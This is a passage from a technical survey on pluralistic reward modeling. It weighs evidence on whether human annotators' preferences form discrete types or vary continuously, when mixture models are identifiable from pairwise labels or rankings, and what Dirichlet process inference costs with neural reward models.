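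The best set of types barely beat a coin flip, which would score about 9,200. Three typologies that Stanley and colleagues specified in advance, including one that divides people into good and evil, scored much worse, between 14,600 and 17,400. A model can do that much worse than a coin flip only if it often assigns high probability to the wrong answer, so part of the gap may come from how extreme each model's probabilities were rather than from the use of types.

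The first experiment also can't show how preferences are distributed in a population, because it tested how people think about others. The agents came in four types, yet a model that started with those types in their correct proportions fitted the participants' predictions worst of all. People apparently thought of the agents' motives as matters of degree. In a second experiment, 73 people made real choices, and Stanley and colleagues described each person by seven continuous parameters, but the comparison with types comes from the first.

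Older studies that Stanley and colleagues cite are more relevant, because they measured people's own choices. In these studies, altruism varied along a spectrum, and a continuous scale picked up differences that the usual categories of prosocial, individualistic and competitive people missed. Even this evidence applies only weakly to judgments of text, because a division of payoffs has a few known dimensions, while two responses can differ in countless ways, and annotators may care about only some of them. Stanley and colleagues also limit their claim to settings with clear, repeated feedback. They suggest that types might work better when information is scarce, as it often is in reward modeling, where most annotators give few labels.

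### What human ratings of responses show

PRISM is one of the few datasets that can be used to look for types among real users, because it records who gave each rating. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed the ratings that 1,396 of its participants gave to 29,347 responses. In each conversation, up to four language models answered the participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured twelve features of each response, such as length and refusal language, and estimated how much the weight on each feature varied between people and between one person's conversations.

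People differed in stable ways on five of the twelve features, most of all on length. On average, a response one standard deviation longer earned a rating 0.23 standard deviations higher, and people's individual weights on length had a standard deviation of 0.17. The analysis assumes that these weights follow a bell curve, in which case about 9% of people prefer shorter responses and the rest prefer longer ones to varying degrees. Vectors would represent that variation better than types. But the analysis did not test for clusters, and two equal-sized groups with weights of 0.06 and 0.40 would have the same average and standard deviation.

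Searching for clusters in the estimated weights probably wouldn't show whether people's preferences fall into types. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated each person's weights from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets correlated at only 0.02 on average. In simulations with stable differences of the estimated size, the correlation for length was still only 0.044, so the low figure doesn't rule out stable differences. But with estimates this unreliable, a clustering algorithm would mostly group noise. By the standard formula for how reliability grows with more data, two estimates of a person's weight on length would correlate at 0.8 only if each used roughly 250 conversations, and the median participant had six.

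For most features, the weights also varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. Some of this variation depends on the request, since length counted for more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial. Some may be inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists 44 cases in PRISM where a person scored the same response to the same prompt twice and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. The search kept only differences of at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how often people contradict themselves. Such variation within one person could also account for some of the roughly 2.6 effective components that Chawla and colleagues found in human Moral Machine choices.

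Demographic groups are the most obvious candidates for ready-made types. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), gender, education and cultural region were the characteristics most consistently associated with the values that people wanted from AI. People with graduate or professional degrees, for example, asked more often for truthfulness and prudence and less often for politeness. Such differences in averages may still say little about an individual's choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu's pooled model, which treats everyone alike, put 65.8% of pairs of responses in the right order. Here is how its accuracy changed when they added information about the person, or simply used a better pooled model:

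| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Demographics and experience with language models | −0.55 |
| Training on participants with similar stated priorities | −0.11 |
| The person's own weights on the features | −0.02 |
| The person's written feedback in other conversations | +0.13 |
| A more flexible pooled model with no personal information | +1.11 |

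A test with real users supports the same conclusion. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the participants two years later for blind conversations with four language models. One model used a learned vector for each participant, and another was trained on everyone's pooled preferences. Participants preferred both to an unmodified model and to one that received a description of the user in its prompt, but the personal vectors did only marginally better than pooled training. Tastes may have changed in two years, and the vectors came from short histories, so this doesn't show that people want the same thing. It suggests that the choice between types and vectors matters less than one might expect when each person gives so little data. Hidden types might do better than vectors here because they share more data between people, but neither study tried them.

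The number of factors in a vector model can't settle the question either. Shenfeld and colleagues needed about six on PRISM, and the table of preferences showed a similar cutoff before they fitted any reward model. Language models supplied many of those preferences, so the figure may partly describe the language models. Even with purely human labels, six factors could reflect six types, many more than six types, or a smooth spread in six dimensions. A population with K types never needs more than K factors, because its table of users' reward differences has only K distinct rows. It may need fewer, because each type can be a different combination of the same factors.

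People's preferences do sometimes form clear groups. The Irish college applicants that Caron and colleagues studied mostly fell into well-separated groups, such as medicine and law. But applicants usually have to commit to one career, which separates them into groups, while people don't have to choose between liking short answers and liking polite ones.

### Types as an approximation

Chidambaram and colleagues defend types only as an approximation. Their theory, unlike their algorithm, lets the weights in people's reward functions follow a general distribution, which can be continuous. On this view, the fact that types don't exist is no objection to using them. Four types capture 88% of the variance along a single axis, and a developer may accept losing the rest in exchange for four models that people can examine.

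The reply is convincing if people differ along one or two main axes, but much less convincing if they differ along seven. Accepting it also means giving up part of the case for interpretability. A developer can still examine what each of the four models does, but shouldn't describe the models as the views of four groups, because the boundaries between the groups would move if K changed.

Limited data doesn't by itself favor types, because a vector model that starts from the population's distribution also lets people share data. If that distribution is known and smooth, averaging over it estimates a person's taste with the smallest expected squared error, however few labels the person has given. Types can do better only when the vector model has the distribution wrong or has too many dimensions to estimate well, which may be common with neural networks and few labels.

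If preferences vary continuously, a Dirichlet process can still be useful, but K describes how finely it divides the range of preferences rather than how many real types exist. A good approximation should become finer as data accumulate, and a Dirichlet process can do this without a new search for K. However, continuity weakens the argument about small groups, because an apparently neglected type with 1% of the annotators may be one end of a bell curve. These people still deserve good answers, but a developer can't infer from the extra type that they form a community with distinct values.

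### Results that would favor each side

A developer could test for types by offering pairs in which the shorter response leaves out more and more detail. Suppose each person accepts the loss up to a limit set by their taste for brevity. The table compares two equal types, with tastes of −0.80 and 0.80, with the bell curve, for limits of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1:

| Detail lost in the shorter response | Choose it if there are two types | Choose it if tastes follow a bell curve |
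|---|---|---|
| Very little | 100% | 84% |
| Little | 50% | 69% |
| Moderate | 50% | 50% |
| Much | 50% | 31% |
| Very much | 0% | 16% |

Types produce steps and a continuum produces a smooth decline. The middle row is the same in both cases, so an even split on one pair of responses can't distinguish types from a continuum. Noise in real choices smooths the steps, so the test would need many people and repeated questions.

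Developers can also test for types by checking how well models predict new choices. If people fall into a few types, a mixture with that many types should predict as well as a model that represents each person as a vector, and the best number of types, K, should not rise as people give more labels. Fitting the mixture to separate halves of each person's labels should also group the same people together. If preferences vary continuously, the best K should keep rising as people give more labels, and the vector model should come to predict better than the mixture.

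Preferences may also fall between distinct types and a continuum, in loose groups whose members differ from one another. A Gaussian mixture over user vectors covers all three cases. It reduces to types if the spread within each group is zero, and to a continuum if one group is enough. A developer could fit this mixture and compare the spread within groups with the distance between them. Puech and colleagues' CODuel already uses such a mixture, but only with simulated students. Fitting one to real people would take many labels from each person and, ideally, many people judging the same pairs. PRISM has neither, because its participants had only a few conversations each and wrote their own prompts.

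## What sparse labels and missing annotator identifiers allow one to learn

A developer can find preference types, or fit a vector for each user, only if a population with a different mix of preferences would have produced different labels. That depends on how many labels each person gave, whether the dataset shows which labels came from the same person, and how many responses people compared at a time.

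### What the datasets record

According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), a list of prompts with winning and losing responses, however long, encodes only the probability that one response beats another.

In some datasets, no individual person made the choice. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains 385,000 preferences inferred from Reddit scores. One comment counts as better than another if it appeared later and still scored higher. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, as *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) notes. People annotated HelpSteer2, but its first release gave only the mean of five annotators' scores. A mean in the middle of the scale could come from five people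 who agree or five who disagree. A later update added the individual annotations, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

PRISM's pseudonymous identifiers link to a profile of each participant (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Community Alignment, which is larger than PRISM, has many conversations per annotator (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). Its annotators marked only the best of four responses, so their order for the other three is unknown, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out. Comparisons in MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, can also be grouped by annotator. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), researchers recruited 32 trained annotators to judge conversations from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The table also draws on *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern,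 Micha and colleagues, 2025), which counts the annotators per pair in three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Size | What a label records | Link to individual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people | Scores from 1 to 100 for up to four opening responses, then for two per turn | Yes, with a profile |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons from five countries | The best of four responses | Yes, with user metadata |
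| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs, about 4 annotators each | A clear or slight preference between two responses | Yes |
| *PERSONAJUDGE* | 32 people, 100 labels each per task | A choice between two responses | Yes |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 pairs with several annotators, 7.6 on average | A choice between two summaries | Yes |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 pairs, about 3.5 annotators each | Scores on several criteria | Individual annotations since the update |
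| SHP | 385,000 pairs | Which comment Reddit users favored | No |
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 pairs in one training mix | GPT-4's judgment | No human annotators |

Researchers can also lose the links between an annotator's labels after collection. *ResponseRank* warns that drawing individual MultiPref comparisons at random could leave only one per annotator, so it samples annotators and keeps all of each one's comparisons. Its test labels are still majority votes, which hide disagreement between annotators. Commercial data may be better than the public sets, since a company that pays annotators presumably knows who gave which label. Outsiders can't check this because, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, major developers have published almost nothing about their annotators' backgrounds or training since 2022.

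### What one label per person hides

Suppose each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and let $d$ be the features of the first response minus those of the second. Half the people have weights $b$ and the other half have exactly opposite weights, $-b$. The share who choose the first response is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(b^\top d)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-b^\top d)=\tfrac12$$

because $\sigma(-t)=1-\sigma(t)$. This holds for every pair of responses. People with no preferences at all also split evenly on every pair, so with one label per person, no amount of data can distinguish the two populations. Chidambaram and colleagues use this example to prove their Lemma 4.1, which states that binary choices do not identify the distribution of weights.

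The problem also affects uneven splits. If 80% of people have weights $b$ and 20% have $-b$, the first response gets a share of $0.8\,\sigma(b^\top d)+0.2\,\sigma(-b^\top d)=0.6\,\sigma(b^\top d)+0.2$. If 60% have weights $b$ and 40% are indifferent, the share is the same. A developer therefore can't tell whether 20% of people want the opposite of what the majority wants or 40% don't care.

As with the 80/20 population, an annotator identifier and a second label from each person make it possible to distinguish two opposed types from indifference in the original example. Suppose each type picks its favorite with probability 0.9 on two questions that divide them. The probability that both of a person's labels match $b$ is then $0.5\times0.9^2+0.5\times0.1^2=0.41$, compared with 0.25 under indifference.

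The abstract of Chidambaram and colleagues' paper states that binary comparisons are insufficient with "finite user data and infinite users", but the lemma covers only one comparison per user. The introduction makes the broader claim that binary comparisons are insufficient "regardless of dataset size". However, Lemma 4.3 in the same paper shows that many binary labels can identify a person's weights $\beta$. If $p$ is the probability that the person chooses the first response, then $\beta^\top d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and enough different pairs give a system of equations with one solution for $\beta$. Chidambaram and colleagues argue that a realistic reward model has so many weights that each person would have to give an enormous number of labels.

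That is a fair objection to recovering each person's weights, but learning how weights are distributed in the population takes much less. Expanding the logistic function around zero shows why:

$$\sigma(t)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{t}{4}-\tfrac{t^3}{48}+\dots$$

Only odd powers of $t$ appear. With one label per person, the population's choices therefore determine the average weight and the average of its cube, but not the average of its square, which measures how much people differ. With two labels from the same person, the probability that both favor the first response contains the term $(\beta^\top d_1)(\beta^\top d_2)/16$, which determines the average square. Higher terms determine the averages of the other even powers. So two linked binary labels from each of infinitely many people identify the distribution, given the linear reward and conditions like those of the theorem on three options below.

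### When anonymous pairs are enough

Lemma 4.1 shows only that some populations cannot be identified from anonymous pairs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types over at least five items is generically identifiable, meaning that the exceptions form a set of measure zero and randomly chosen scores would almost never be among them. Types with exactly opposite weights are among the exceptions.

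Counting unknowns suggests why the theorem needs five items. With $n$ items, each of the two types has $n-1$ free scores and the mixture has one free share, making $2n-1$ unknowns. The data give one probability per pair, and so $n(n-1)/2$ equations. Four items give 6 equations for 7 unknowns, and five give 10 equations for 9 unknowns. With $K$ types there are $Kn-1$ unknowns, so a developer needs at least $2K+1$ items. Enough equations don't guarantee a unique solution, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues needed algebraic geometry to prove uniqueness for two types.

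Chawla and colleagues' experiments easily pass this count, with 50 items for at most five components. Annotators see at most four responses at a time in PRISM and Community Alignment, and two in many other datasets. A reward model can still combine evidence from different prompts, because the same network scores all of them. But the result depends on how the network generalizes from one prompt to another, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows every choice probability exactly. Two nearly opposite types may be identifiable in theory but require far more data to identify than anyone has.

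### Choices among three responses

Asking people to choose among three responses can reveal a division that pairwise comparisons do not. For example, the two opposed types each pick their favorite of A and B with probability 0.9. If a third response, C, has features halfway between those of A and B, the first type chooses A, C and B with probabilities 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13, and the second type reverses the probabilities of A and B. In the combined population, A and B each get 38% of the choices and C gets 23%, whereas indifferent people would choose each response a third of the time.

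Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem by the economists Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari that covers the general case. One choice from each of infinitely many people identifies the whole distribution of weights, $f(\beta)$, if the reward is linear in known features and four conditions hold:

- People choose among at least three options.
- The options' features vary in every direction around zero, including by small amounts. Formally, their possible values contain an open set around zero.
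- A person's weights are independent of the features of the responses that the person sees.
- The moments $m_l=\int\|\beta\|^l f(\beta)\,d\beta$ are finite and don't grow too fast, in the sense that $\sum_{l\ge1} m_l^{-1/l}$ is infinite. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy this.

The example depends on the reward being linear. If everyone liked A and B equally and C a little less, the choices would also split 38% for A, 38% for B and 23% for C. A linear reward rules this out, because C is halfway between A and B and so can't score below both of them. A neural network could give C the lowest score. Chidambaram and colleagues leave identification with nonlinear rewards as an open question.

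Independence is also doubtful in PRISM and Community Alignment, the datasets that otherwise suit the theorem best, because participants write their own prompts. In PRISM, a participant's tastes also influence which responses appear. Kirk and colleagues explain that the model a participant rates highest in the opening turn generates all the later responses in that conversation.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three options against two on their personality data, in which simulated users choose phrases that suit them. The first two personalities have exactly opposite weights and make up 30% of users each, and a third makes up the remaining 40%. Each user gave only one label. The table shows accuracy:

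| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everybody | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with the true personality labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Adding a third option raised accuracy for the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, and slightly lowered it for the other. Weighted by the personalities' shares, accuracy was about 60% with three options and 58% with two, the same as for a single model. Identifiability evidently doesn't guarantee that EM will find the types in realistic data.

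The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of identifiability. A choice among three options can carry up to 1.58 bits, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two, so three options might help even if pairs were enough to identify the types. A comparison with two linked binary labels per user would have shown whether the third option has any advantage over an identifier.

### Longer rankings and generated responses

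A full ranking contains several choices by the same person, so it links them even without an annotator identifier. In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask how long rankings must be to separate $K$ Plackett-Luce types. They adapt a 2016 result by Zhao, Piech and Xia that the mixture is not identifiable if the ranking length $m$ is at most $2K-1$. Two types therefore need rankings of at least four responses, and four types need at least eight.

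The proof uses types that give the same score to every response but one. The probability of a ranking then depends only on where that one response appears, so $m$ numbers describe each type. If $m$ is less than $2K$, some combination of the probabilities from $2K$ such types, with both positive and negative weights, adds up to zero for every ranking. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two different mixtures that produce the same distribution of rankings.

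Like Lemma 4.1, this result shows only that some mixtures aren't identifiable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proved that choices among three items at a time are generically enough to identify a mixture of two types if there are at least four items in total. The economists' theorem establishes more with three options because it links many different choices through shared features.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses. Suppose half the people in one population rank them A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In a second population, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. If we see only rankings of three responses, the populations look the same. For A, B and C, for example, both produce A, B, C half the time and B, A, C the other half. Only a ranking of all four shows whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

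To make the mixture identifiable, Li and colleagues lengthen each ranking by generating more responses with the base model and placing them, unordered, below the ones people ranked. They prove that adding at least $K$ responses is enough if these responses have distinct scores. To check whether the new responses belong at the bottom, they used ranking models trained on each UltraFeedback criterion to score them. More than 81% scored below the existing responses, and none reached the top two places.

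However, the proof applies to data in which the generated responses can appear anywhere in a person's ranking. In the actual data, the algorithm always puts them last, which adds no information about the person's type. If we add a generated response E to the end of each three-response ranking in the example, both populations produce A, B, C, E and B, A, C, E equally often, so they remain indistinguishable.

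MoPLEx nevertheless did much better than earlier mixtures in Li and colleagues' experiments. They used UltraFeedback rankings by four criteria and pairwise choices from 12 demographic profiles in a dataset called Persona. Clustering accuracy is the share of held-out rankings that the method assigned to the right criterion or profile:

| Method | Clustering, UltraFeedback | Clustering, Persona | Ranking accuracy, UltraFeedback | Ranking accuracy, Persona |
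|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRo | 26.6% | 19.6% | 57.7% | 53.2% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2% | 18.4% | 60.6% | 49.8% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 18.3% | 59.3% | 49.6% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% | 75.0% | 76.4% |

The generated responses explain only a small part of this advantage. Without them, MoPLEx still reached a ranking accuracy of 70.7% on UltraFeedback, over 10 points above the best earlier mixture. Replacing the rankings with pairwise comparisons gave 71.6%. Most of the advantage must come from other differences in how Li and colleagues trained the models.

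The 57% accuracy on Persona suggests that the prompts or responses differed between the 12 profiles and that the model used those differences. A choice between two responses has only two outcomes, so a method can predict at most two of the profiles for any given pair. If the profiles are equally common and the pair itself gives no clue, the method can be right at most 2 times in 12, or 17% of the time. Clues in the prompts or responses could be useful in practice, but they aren't evidence that longer rankings solved the identification problem.

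### How many labels it takes to place one person

Even when a developer knows every type's reward function, it takes many labels to assign a person to a type with confidence. Suppose two equally common types choose the first response with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 on contested pairs, and agree on all other pairs. On average, each contested label adds the following to the log-odds in favor of the person's true type:

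$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}+0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.7}=0.4\log\frac{7}{3}\approx0.34$$

A probability of 95% corresponds to log-odds of $\log 19\approx2.94$, which takes about 9 contested labels. If only a fifth of the pairs are contested, the person must give about 43 labels. Rarer types need more evidence, because the method starts out expecting the person to belong to the other type:

| Share of the person's type | Contested labels needed | Total labels if a fifth are contested |
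|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 43 |
| 20% | 13 | 64 |
| 10% | 15 | 76 |
| 1% | 22 | 111 |

These figures are averages, and some people's answers will point to the wrong type. With exactly nine contested labels from each person and equally common types, a majority vote would assign only 90% of people to the correct type. Reaching 95% would take 15 contested labels per person, or 75 labels per person including the uncontested ones.

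The 100 labels per task in *PERSONAJUDGE* would be enough for all but the rarest type in the table. PRISM has too few comparisons for most people. The median participant's six conversations give at most 36 pairs of opening responses, and pairs from the same ranking are partly redundant. These calculations also assume that the reward functions are known, but in practice the developer has to learn them from the same labels.

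Showing people responses they are more likely to disagree about can reduce the number of labels needed. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that ordinary sampling rarely produces such responses. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who each saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among responses written to reflect different values. People's choices varied widely, but the English responses of 21 language models matched the preferences of only 41% of participants. When a model generated four responses to the same prompt, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases. Asking the model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised this to 60%.

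If this method raised the share of contested pairs from a fifth to two fifths, assigning a person to a type would take 22 labels instead of 43. It would also make people seem more divided than they are in ordinary use, so the developer would need a separate sample to learn how often the types disagree there.

The survey also offers evidence on whether preference types exist. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues averaged each person's choices, the scores formed a single peak around balanced values instead of separate clusters. But each person saw only about seven prompts on each of the two main value dimensions, so noise could have merged two groups into one peak.

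### Matching the split without identifying anyone

Halpern and colleagues accept that anonymous labels can't recover the true types. They aim instead for pairwise calibration, meaning that the share of reward functions that prefer a response matches the share of people who do. If $p^*$ is the true share who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, a set of $k$ reward functions with weights $\alpha_j$ is $\varepsilon$-calibrated if

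$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)]-p^*(x,y_1,y_2)\Big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

For each pair, a reward function counts toward the response it scores higher, however large the difference in scores. If 80% of people prefer A to B, the reward functions that score A higher should have a total weight of 0.8.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward functions needs to grow only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many kinds of people there are. If we draw $k$ people at random and use their reward functions, the expected squared error on a pair is $p^*(1-p^*)/k$. This is at most $1/(4k)$, so 25 reward functions would keep the average at or below 0.01. The size of a calibrated set therefore reflects the required accuracy, not the number of types. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even with a single prompt and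 known shares.

Halpern and colleagues train one reward function at a time. The first fits the observed shares, each later one fits the remaining error, and the method then adjusts all the weights. They tested sets of up to eight reward functions on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, Reddit TL;DR and PersonalLLM, whose labels come from models. Two to four functions were enough to beat the best possible single vote on new prompts, and the gains tapered off at around six.

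That comparison uses a weak baseline. A single deterministic vote for A has a squared error of 0.04 when 80% of people prefer A, but an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward can predict 80% exactly. The experiments don't show whether several reward functions match the preference shares better than one whose scores give probabilities.

Sparse labels are less of a problem for this method than for assigning people to preference types. If four annotators label a pair on which the population is evenly divided, the observed share preferring one response has an expected squared error of 0.0625. Halpern and colleagues show that this noise adds the same amount on average to the measured error of every set of reward functions, so it doesn't favor one set over another. Labeling more pairs can make up for having few annotators per pair.

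But perfect calibration doesn't guarantee that the reward functions represent real people. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. People then split evenly on every pair. Two reward functions, one ranking the responses B, A, C and the other C, A, B, also split evenly on every pair, so they are perfectly calibrated. A developer who trained a policy on each would give B to half the users, although nobody ranks B first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest collecting rankings or choices among several responses.

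### What this means for a prior on the number of types

Most of these limits apply to every approach. Without identifiers or longer rankings, a fixed mixture, a Dirichlet process and a distribution over user vectors can learn only from the share of annotators who prefer each response in a pair. If two populations produce the same shares, none of these methods can distinguish them from the data. With identifiers but few labels per person, the methods can estimate the distribution of preferences in the population more easily than the preferences of any individual.

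A nonparametric prior also assigns a probability to each number of types, even when the labels contain no information about it. Suppose 100 people each label one pair, the pairs are unrelated, and the prior favors neither response. The labels are equally probable under every grouping of these people, so the prior alone determines the result. The model's probability that there is only one type is 88% with a concentration parameter of 0.025, the value Zuccato and colleagues used in their simulations, and 1% with a concentration parameter of 1.

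Without annotator identifiers, a Dirichlet process has to group comparisons instead of people, so the number of types becomes the number of groups of comparisons, and its expected value grows with the number of comparisons. With a concentration parameter of 1, the expected number of types is about 7 for 1,000 people, but about 12 for the 100,000 comparisons they produce if each person gives 100 labels.

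The small groups that should benefit from an open number of types are the hardest to learn about. A person in the 1% group from the table must give about 111 labels before the model can assign them to that group with 95% confidence, even if the group's preferences are already known. A Dirichlet process could discover the group by pooling weaker evidence from many members, but only if identifiers link each member's labels.

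Developers can check how much of a nonparametric model's result comes from the data by fitting the model with several concentration parameters. If the probabilities of different numbers of types change substantially, the labels don't determine the number, and a more elaborate inference method won't fix that.

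## What nonparametric inference costs when rewards are neural networks

Caron and colleagues' model of Irish college applicants has one rating per program in each group, or about 19,000 ratings across 35 groups. A reward model built on a language model has billions of weights for a single preference type. Inference methods that work well on a list of ratings can become very slow or fail at that size.

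### Gibbs sampling for rankings

Gibbs sampling explores the posterior by updating one unknown at a time, drawing its new value from its distribution given the data and the current values of the other unknowns. One pass over all the unknowns is called a sweep. After enough sweeps, the draws behave like samples from the posterior.

Each draw is cheap if its distribution has a standard form, as it does in Caron and colleagues' model. For a single group, the rating $u_g$ of program $g$ has the update

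$$u_g\mid\text{everything else}\;\sim\;\mathrm{Gamma}(n_g,\;\tau+t_g)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of applicants who listed the program, $t_g$ is the total simulated waiting time during which the program was still available to be picked, and $\tau$ is a constant of the prior. If 30 applicants listed a program, $t_g=14$ and $\tau=1$, the new rating comes from a gamma distribution with mean $30/15=2$. A computer can make thousands of such draws in a fraction of a second.

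The distribution of a neural network's weights given a set of labels has no standard form, so a sampler can't draw from it directly. The sampler can instead use the Metropolis-Hastings method, which proposes a small random change to the weights and accepts or rejects it based on how it affects the fit. But most random changes to a large trained network make it worse, so the steps must be tiny and the sampler moves slowly.

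Opening a new type is also hard, because the probability of doing so depends on an average over the base distribution $G_0$. For a neural reward, that average is an integral over billions of weights, and the sampler has to evaluate it for every annotator in every sweep.

### Algorithm 8

Neal (2000), in *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models*, found a way to avoid the integral by adding temporary candidates. His method is widely known as Algorithm 8. *Modelling latent individual heterogeneity in mark-recapture data with Dirichlet process priors* (2015) and *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) both describe it. Applied to annotators, with $c$ candidates, it works as follows:

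1. Take annotator $i$ out of their current type and count the remaining members $m_k$ of each type.
2. Draw $c$ temporary reward functions from $G_0$. If the annotator was the only member of their type, keep that type's reward function as one of the candidates and draw the other $c-1$.
3. Assign the annotator to existing type $k$ with probability proportional to $m_k\prod_j p_k(i,j)$, or to a candidate with probability proportional to $\frac{a}{c}$ times the probability it gives to the person's labels.
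4. Discard the candidates that the annotator didn't join.

After visiting everyone, the sampler updates each type's reward function using its members' labels.

*A Bayesian Model for Supervised Clustering with the Dirichlet Process Prior* (2009) explains that the sampler converges to the correct posterior with any finite number of candidates, and uses eight in its experiments. Statisticians still use the idea for complicated components. For example, *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits* (2026) draws a single candidate tree each time.

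But a valid sampler can still be too slow to use. Suppose an annotator has given 30 labels, and the best existing type has 200 members and gives each label a probability of 0.6. A reward function trained on people with this annotator's tastes would give each label 0.7. A randomly initialized network knows nothing about good responses, so it gives each label about 0.5 if its scores are close together, and does worse on average if they are far apart. With $a=1$, the odds of choosing each candidate over the existing type would be

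$$\text{random: }\frac{1}{200}\Big(\frac{0.5}{0.6}\Big)^{30}\approx\frac{1}{47{,}000}\qquad\text{trained: }\frac{1}{200}\Big(\frac{0.7}{0.6}\Big)^{30}\approx\frac12$$

The sampler would choose the trained candidate about a third of the time, but a draw from $G_0$ will almost never resemble it. In the earlier example of a person who quickly got a new type, both existing types predicted that person's choices worse than chance. Real annotators share many preferences, such as preferring answers that address the question, so an existing type will usually predict their choices better than a random network does.

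Drawing more candidates doesn't help much. It steadies the estimate of the average, but the average itself stays low because nearly every network in $G_0$ is useless. Twenty people with the same unusual taste might well need their own type, but a sampler that moves one person at a time has to put the first of them in a bad type before the others can join. Jain and Neal's split-merge procedure helps by proposing to divide or combine whole groups at once, but it still needs a reasonable reward function for each new group.

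A better base distribution would help more. If $G_0$ were centered on the reward model trained on everyone's labels, with random variation around it, a candidate would start with the preferences most people share. A candidate that also gave each label a probability of 0.6 would have odds of 1 in 200.

### Counting the evaluations

Suppose 1,000 annotators each label 30 pairs, giving 60,000 responses to score. Scoring them with four separate reward models takes 240,000 network evaluations per assignment step. With one shared network and four small heads, it takes 60,000, because the shared network, which accounts for most of the computation, runs once per response.

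The table compares five EM iterations with 5,000 sweeps of Algorithm 8, using eight candidates per annotator. It counts only the evaluations needed to assign people to types, and leaves out training:

| Work | Four separate models | Shared network, four heads |
|---|---|---|
| One EM assignment step | 240,000 | 60,000 |
| Five EM iterations | 1.2 million | 300,000 |
| One sweep of Algorithm 8 | 720,000 | 60,000 |
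| 5,000 sweeps | 3.6 billion | 300 million |

With separate models, the sampler also has to create 8,000 new networks in every sweep, one for each candidate. Shared networks avoid most of that work because each candidate is only a new head.

EM needs few iterations because it only has to find one good solution. A sampler has to visit many plausible groupings, and each sweep usually changes little, so it needs many sweeps to produce the equivalent of a few independent samples. Even 5,000 sweeps may not be enough, given that four of Chawla and colleagues' fits converged poorly with only 50 items. EM may need several starting points, but even ten would take only 12 million evaluations with separate models.

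Training widens the gap. Chidambaram and colleagues' DPO runs took about 15 minutes each on eight processors. At that rate, retraining a model for each of four types would take about an hour per sweep, or nearly seven months for 5,000 sweeps. A practical sampler would make smaller updates in each sweep, but it would then need more sweeps.

Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues similarly argued in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that, for Dirichlet process mixtures with deep networks, sampling converges too slowly and variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimization, relies on assumptions that are too restrictive. These objections are strong against inferring a full posterior over every network weight, but a developer can leave the number of types open without one.

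### Point estimates for the networks

If we keep a single best estimate of each type's reward function, as EM does, and use the Dirichlet process only for the types' shares, we can apply truncated variational inference. This method sets an upper limit $T$ on the number of types, which can be larger than the number we expect to need, and finds the simple distribution that best approximates the posterior. Variational methods for the Dirichlet process date back to at least 2004.

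Let $\gamma_{ik}$ be annotator $i$'s responsibility for type $k$, and let $q(v_k)$ be the approximate distribution of the stick-breaking fraction $v_k$. For the last type, $v_T=1$, so that it takes whatever is left of the stick. With the reward functions held fixed, we maximize the lower bound

$$\mathcal F=\sum_{i,k}\gamma_{ik}\Big(\mathbb E[\log w_k]+\sum_j\log p_k(i,j)-\log\gamma_{ik}\Big)-\sum_{k<T}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(v_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Beta}(1,a)\big)$$

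Only the first part depends on the responsibilities. Setting its derivative to zero, with each person's responsibilities adding up to 1, gives

$$\gamma_{ik}\;\propto\;\exp\big(\mathbb E[\log w_k]\big)\prod_j p_k(i,j)$$

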